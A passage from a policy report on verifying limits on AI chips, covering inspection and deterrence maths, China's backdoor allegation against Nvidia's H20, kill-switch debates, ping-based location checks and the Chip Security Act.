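Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is less optimistic. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya thinks that full protection against a highly capable attacker is unlikely in the near future and may never be possible. The paper therefore relies mainly on guarding the building, with seals and unclonable keys as extra layers. CNAS suggests offering public prizes for finding flaws in the security features of today's AI chips, as a cheaper way to learn who is right.

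### Guards and random inspections

Cankaya's plan covers a future agreement between rival states such as the United States and China. Cameras, sensors or guards would record who enters a data centre and which devices they touch, and inspectors would check a random sample of the equipment. The whole verification system should cost less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent, which is $4,000 or $400 for a $40,000 chip.

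A random sample can reveal tampering without a check of every chip:

chance of finding tampering ≈ 1 − (1 − a × d)^k

Here a is the share of chips the operator has altered, d is the chance that an inspector recognises an altered chip, and k is the number of chips inspected. Suppose an operator alters 100 of 10,000 chips. If inspectors always recognise an altered chip, checking 300 gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If they recognise only one in ten, they need to check about 3,000 for the same chance. The evidence on tamper detection is poor, so it is hard to say which figure is closer to the truth.

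Inspectors could also measure each chip's speed, which would reveal an unlocked chip even if it looked untouched. But some unlocks are reversible, including the firmware attack on the CMP 170HX. An owner with enough warning could restore the limit before the inspectors arrived, so they would have to visit unannounced or monitor the chips continuously.

Deterrence does not require certain detection. Cankaya cites the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell for the condition under which a covert attacker has no reason to cheat:

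chance of being caught × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

If a throttle halves the speed of $40,000 chips, unlocking 100 of them is worth about $4 million. With a 95 percent chance of detection, any penalty above about $4.2 million should deter the operator. With a 10 percent chance, the penalty would have to exceed $40 million.

An attacker can improve the odds by practising in private on copies of the equipment and using only methods that work reliably. Even then, Cankaya argues, the attacker has to defeat every layer of protection at once, and a single failure may expose the scheme. But a failed check does not prove that anyone cheated, because faulty equipment can produce the same result. The threat of punishment is a weaker deterrent if operators can blame every anomaly on a fault, but treating every fault as cheating could cause an agreement to collapse. Cankaya proposes testing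 the system to find its common false alarms and agreeing in advance on how to investigate other failed checks.

Inspection works best against a company that would lose its licence, customers or supply of chips if caught. An openly adversarial state could turn the inspectors away. The regulator would then know something was wrong but could not restore the limit. Only protections inside the chips would still restrict their speed, and the state could attack those for as long as it liked.

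## China's 2025 allegation of backdoors in the H20

Seals and inspections guard against owners tampering with a chip's speed limit, but owners may themselves worry that the maker or a foreign government could slow or disable chips they have paid for. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US export rules. Nvidia denied the allegation, and China does not seem to have published any evidence for it.

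### The summons and Nvidia's denial

The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, complained of "serious security issues". According to a news report quoted by Schneier (2025) in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, the regulator cited a claim by unnamed US AI experts that the chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology". It also demanded documentation of the alleged backdoor, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. The US government had reversed its restriction on H20 sales weeks earlier.

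Within a week, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) describes Reber as a former US government cybersecurity official, so his statement may not have reassured Beijing. Much of the post was aimed at US policymakers, some of whom wanted to require controls that could disable GPUs remotely.

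### The evidence on each side

The quoted charge doesn't describe any test, code or circuit. A reader commenting on Schneier's post reported that Paul Triolo, a China technology analyst, was "skeptical" of a deliberate backdoor because the announcement gave so little detail.

The regulator may have been drawing on a Reuters story from May 2025. US Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who had designed computer chips, said in the story that much of the technology for tracking chips was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts agreed. Foster also planned a bill to stop chips from starting up without a proper licence. Tracking and the start-up lock closely match the regulator's two complaints. But a chip can contain the technology needed for tracking without anyone using it to track the chip, and Foster's proposal for a start-up lock suggests that Nvidia's chips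 did not already have one.

Other readers of Schneier questioned how a remote shutdown would work. A GPU sits inside a host computer that handles the networking, so an owner can block outside commands by isolating the data centre. A chip that needed regular "stay alive" messages would stop working in isolation, but the owner would soon notice. These objections don't rule out a hidden trigger that needs no network connection, such as a date or a particular piece of data.

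Readers also had to take Nvidia's denial on trust, because Reber's post included no technical documentation or test results and did not invite outsiders to inspect the chips. Nvidia may have given the regulator more information in private, but no document could prove that a chip had no hidden functions.

### Three meanings of "backdoor"

The dispute ran together several kinds of control that have different consequences for a buyer.

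| Type of control | Example | Who can use it after the sale | What a buyer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden access route | The alleged H20 backdoor | Anyone who knows how | Tests might find one but cannot rule it out |
| Disclosed control | A renewable licence | Whoever holds the signing key | How it works, but not how the key holder will use it |
| Fixed limit | A chip built with fewer arithmetic units | Nobody | The chip's speed, by running a standard program |

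A speed limit does not need a hidden access route, and secrecy would defeat part of its purpose, since a regulator wants owners to know that the limit exists. If the limit never has to change, the maker can build it into the silicon and keep no control over the chip afterwards. But Aguirre wants governments to be able to adjust the cap, and a licensing scheme has to let someone withhold permission, so both need a disclosed means of controlling the chip after it is made.

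A disclosed control can still give its holder a lot of power. For most owners, RAND's cut to 1 percent of computing performance would be almost as bad as a shutdown. A simple estimate of the risk to a buyer is:

expected loss = chance of being cut off × share of speed lost × value of the chips

Suppose a company buys 10,000 chips at $40,000 each and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the licence issuer will cut it off soon after delivery. The expected loss is about $40 million if a cutoff would slow the chips to 1 percent of full speed, and $20 million if it would slow them to half. The company might demand a discount of at least that much. A maker could lower the risk by building in a minimum speed that no licence decision can reduce, but then smugglers could also run unlicensed chips at that speed.

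### What a buyer could verify

A speed test measures only how fast a chip runs today. It cannot assure a regulator that the owner is unable to raise the speed limit, or assure the buyer that nobody else can lower it.

Attestation does not help a buyer who distrusts the maker, because it relies on the maker's keys and the maker's account of what the firmware does. The buyer could refuse firmware updates to keep out new controls, but this would not remove any already present.

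The buyer could run some chips for months with no outside connection, which should expose a licence that expires during the test but not a timer set for later. Another reader of Schneier's post suggested grinding down sample chips layer by layer and comparing them with known good ones. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so this would be an enormous job, and the buyer would first need a chip or a complete design that it trusted.

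A chipmaker could make this easier by publishing the design of the circuit that enforces the limit. Petrie's public-key security blocks, for example, hold no secret, so publishing their design would not help owners forge licences. Buyers or their governments could inspect the published design and compare it with chips sampled from several shipments. They would still have to look for undisclosed circuits elsewhere on the chip.

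### The security case against kill switches

Nvidia argues that a kill switch is a vulnerability no matter who is meant to control it. Its GPUs are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, so a hacker who took over the switch could do great damage. Reber compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. He thinks good security relies on several layers of protection so that no single failure can bring down a system.

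Reber's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government could obtain keys to read the messages the chip encrypted. Researchers found serious flaws in the design, and the government abandoned the programme after a public backlash.

The argument is strongest against a chip that switches off when it receives a signed command. Someone who stole the signing key could disable every chip that accepts it, and thieves have already stolen firmware keys from PC makers.

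With licences, a thief who had the issuer's key could give chips extra licences but couldn't use the key to turn them off. An attack that stopped the issuer from sending out licences would be more dangerous. If each licence lasted 30 days and chips renewed them on different dates, about a thirtieth of the chips would slow down on each day of the outage. Longer licences would give the issuer more time to recover but would also delay the regulator's cut-offs.

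Nvidia's objection hardly applies to a fixed speed limit, which gives an attacker nothing to switch off. Nvidia itself has sold products with built-in speed limits, including the CMP 170HX. It also already controls the key that signs its GPU firmware. Someone who stole that key could write firmware that disabled the chips, but the owners would have to install it or the thief would need access to their computers.

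### Whether buyers would turn to rivals

The Washington think tank CSIS worries more about lost trust than about technical flaws. Its *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that enforcement features could make American chips look like tools of US regulation and help suppliers in Europe and Israel that seem more neutral. It notes that after the Clipper Chip, European and Asian firms advertised alternatives on privacy and sovereignty grounds. More recently, Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter, partly over concerns about US control through its software. Rising costs also played a part, so the example does not show how much distrust mattered on its own.

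Nobody has shown that the H20 had an embedded security feature, though CSIS treats the dispute as an early example of a backlash against such features. The dispute is better evidence that suspicion alone can cause a backlash, especially when members of Congress are publicly proposing remote controls. Leaving a control out of a chip might therefore not be enough to win back a suspicious buyer.

It is hard to tell how much the allegation affected sales, because China wanted to develop its own AI chips and so had a reason to discourage purchases whether or not it believed the backdoor claim. In January 2026, China allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy Nvidia's H200, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. This was a change in position, as Beijing tried to balance its need for AI chips against its wish to develop its own. Nvidia's sales of licensed chips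 to China later that year show that distrust did not end demand. Buyers also had few alternatives, since Huawei's output was far smaller than Nvidia's.

Supporters of chip tracking expect it to increase exports. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* argues that without tracking, the United States must either block sales to regions with a high risk of smuggling or let the smuggling continue. Blocking sales also pushes countries in those regions towards Chinese suppliers. A country that could prove where its chips were might be allowed to buy more.

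This argument is most convincing for countries that already trust the United States to some extent. China would gain less from a check designed mainly to keep chips out of China. CSIS prefers voluntary checks that give cooperative buyers easier access, which would also show how many buyers accept those terms.

### How the Chip Security Act dropped throttling

The best-known US proposal for tracking chips is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security has too few resources to follow smuggled chips through long supply chains. The bill would shift some of that work to exporters and the chips.

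The first version of the bill, U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), could also have led to speed limits. It would have required the Commerce Department to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, and allowed the department to require suitable methods later. CSIS understood this to include throttling. In June 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga offered a later version, U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an amendment to the House defence bill.

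| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Chips must have location verification | Chips must have some reliable way to detect illegal diversion |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year |
| Methods to study for later use | Preventing tampering, verifying workloads, modifying illegally acquired chips | Preventing tampering |
| Kill switches | Not mentioned | The Act does not direct the department to require them |

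Both versions also allow the department to study any other method it considers appropriate. It is unclear whether China's complaint influenced the changes. The sponsors had a revised draft by 15 July 2025, two weeks before the summons (U.S. House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025)).

The June 2026 version states that nothing in it directs the department to require a mechanism that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, which a speed limit would clearly do. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund describes similar wording as an explicit ban on kill switches. This seems too strong, because a law that does not direct an agency to do something may still leave the agency free to do it. Lawyers could argue over whether the department's power to require "enhanced" mechanisms extends that far, and a wary foreign buyer would have reason to want an outright ban.

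The later version also lets exporters use site inspections, or statements from a trusted US company that controls the chips, instead of electronic tracking. These alternatives would suit data centres with no outside connection. But Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill calls only for "periodic" inspections, which operators might be able to prepare for.

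### How a location check works

In a ping-based location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. The signal cannot travel faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server within 1 millisecond is at most 100 km away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore over fibre. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says such timing checks can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km), which would require a reply in about 0.8 milliseconds.

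Critics cited by CSIS worry that smugglers could deceive the location check with VPNs, proxies or artificial delays. But a delay can only make a chip look farther away, so it would not help a chip in Shenzhen pass as one in Singapore. A more serious attack would extract the chip's secret key and use it on a computer near the server. The TEE.fail attack on Nvidia's attestation used a related deception.

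A chip's failure to reply is hard to interpret because, as CSIS notes, large cloud companies do not run all their chips at once and some data centres restrict or block internet access. Regulators would therefore have to follow up on many unresponsive chips that had not been smuggled.

Advocates stress that the check does little. Under the Action Fund's definitions, it is not a backdoor, because it is documented and uses existing secure channels. It is not a kill switch, because a chip that moved to another country would keep running as before. It also would not be spyware, because it would not reveal the chip's data or computations.

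The Action Fund adds that the chip's owner would control the software. This should reassure buyers, but it also makes the software easier to disable or alter. That may be acceptable for a location check, because a failed check can prompt an inspection, but a speed limit would have no effect while the owner had it switched off.

### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia had been more positive in private, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He said Nvidia gave no written assurance, but when the talks turned to technical safeguards, its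 representatives answered, "yeah, of course we can do this".

This is one politician's recollection, and Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it. But there is other evidence that the basic method works, as *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s. The demonstration doesn't show whether the checks would work reliably for millions of chips around the world, so the industry's doubts could still be reasonable.

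Cost seems a weaker objection. CSIS estimates that the firmware update would cost less than $1 million and that 100 to 500 servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the highest figure is only about $2 per chip, based on the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. The estimate leaves out staff, audits and investigations, which companies would also have to pay for. CBO (2026), the budget office of the US Congress, expects the bill's cost to private companies to stay below the legal threshold for expensive mandates.

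Six companies that track sensitive shipments wrote a letter supporting the bill, according to Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*. Such companies might gain business from the bill. Its sponsors concede in a March 2026 letter published by Senator Tom Cotton's office that "no tool is foolproof".

### Fleet Intelligence and the defence bill

Nvidia already offers software that could do some of this tracking. In December 2025 it introduced a tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, that helps data-centre operators monitor their GPUs, and described it as "opt-in". In August 2025, Reber had distinguished optional software that the user controls from a hardware backdoor.

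On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The software lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. It estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

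*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes the tool as free and open-source, so customers can inspect at least the published code. One Nvidia reseller with customers in Malaysia told Martin that it would gladly adopt the software if that helped get approval to buy GPUs, but worried that the government's wider rules would slow down honest business.

Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 data-centre GPUs when Nvidia made the announcement, less than 2 percent of the number that Epoch AI expects the company to make in 2026. Nvidia did not announce any way for the software to slow a chip. Location reports could help a regulator count an operator's chips, but they would not limit how fast the chips run.

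The Chip Security Act might soon require some form of checking for all exported AI data-centre chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. By November it was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering for the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled support for a group of bills to tighten controls on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). As of 5 December, Congress had not passed the final text.

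Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before each chip could connect. This would give the licence issuer a kind of control over working chips that the June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act does not require.
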